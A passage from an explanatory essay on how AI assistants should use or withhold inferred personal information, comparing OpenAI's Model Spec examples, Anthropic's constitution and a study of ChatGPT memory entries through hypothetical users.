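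Daniel's case is less comfortable. His instruction to back the policy outranks the assistant's guess about his opinion, and if his employer configured the assistant, the employer's instructions outrank his. OpenAI's examples of sensitive facts are mostly things people have already disclosed somewhere. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and later wants to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. Another user is inviting people to a birthday party for his friend Leo, who has recently stopped drinking. The invitation should propose ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety.

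In another example, the model finds a severe peanut allergy mentioned in an old order confirmation. Before ordering a meal from a different restaurant, it should ask the user whether to add a note about the allergy. OpenAI considers it a mistake to ignore the allergy or to tell the restaurant without asking.

Asking about peanuts carries almost no risk, whereas asking Daniel or stating the assumption could expose him. Another rule reported by KIberblick fits his case better. It says that a model shouldn't use or mention context merely because it is available, but should weigh the benefit against risks such as misinterpretation and disclosure to the wrong audience. The assistant should therefore write Daniel's letter without using or mentioning its guess, which is also the best choice under the payoffs when the penalty for asking is 6.

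Under the Spec, models should also give full and accurate answers when asked how they used context. If an assistant had quietly changed Daniel's news to suit his private opinion, anyone using his account could ask it why.

#### Letting people bind themselves

Ruth might tell the assistant one Sunday never to show her the hostile website, and then ask for it at midnight. OpenAI has a rule for a similar case, where someone asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model should check with them and order it if they confirm the exception. According to Clubic, the model shouldn't check with them about cupcakes for their child's class.

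Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to set restrictions on themselves that are harder to undo than this. Ruth would probably benefit from a stronger restriction, since she can confirm an exception with one word and is at her weakest at midnight. But Samuel might use the same kind of restriction to block anything sympathetic to gay people, and then find it hard to undo when he began to have doubts. A one-day delay before an exception takes effect might suit both of them, because it would outlast a passing impulse but still let them change their minds.

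#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgment than on rules. It wants Claude to care about people's deeper interests and to treat them as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. If Ruth asks for a hostile article, the first aim is a reason to remind her of what she said on Sunday, and the second is a reason to give her the article if she still wants it. A summary Anthropic published in January 2026 lists protecting sensitive information among the considerations Claude has to balance.

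Anthropic also says that clear rules are better than judgment when errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what a model will do. Inferences about secrets like Daniel's seem to meet that condition. He has to decide what to type before he knows how the assistant will use it, and a promise that it will use good judgment doesn't help him much when he could lose his job.

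#### Rules and practice

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* reports a study of 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created about 96 per cent of the entries without an explicit request. About 52 per cent contained what the researchers classed as psychological insights, such as motivations and states of mind. The researchers could trace about 84 per cent of all the entries directly to something the user had said, so most were not guesses about hidden traits. But if Omar mentioned his envy once, while asking for help with a card, ChatGPT might add it to his profile.

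KIberblick suggests that users test the new rules by asking the model why it personalised an answer. Omar could do this at home and delete the entry if he found one. If Daniel asked on his work account, the reply might put the assistant's guess about him in writing.
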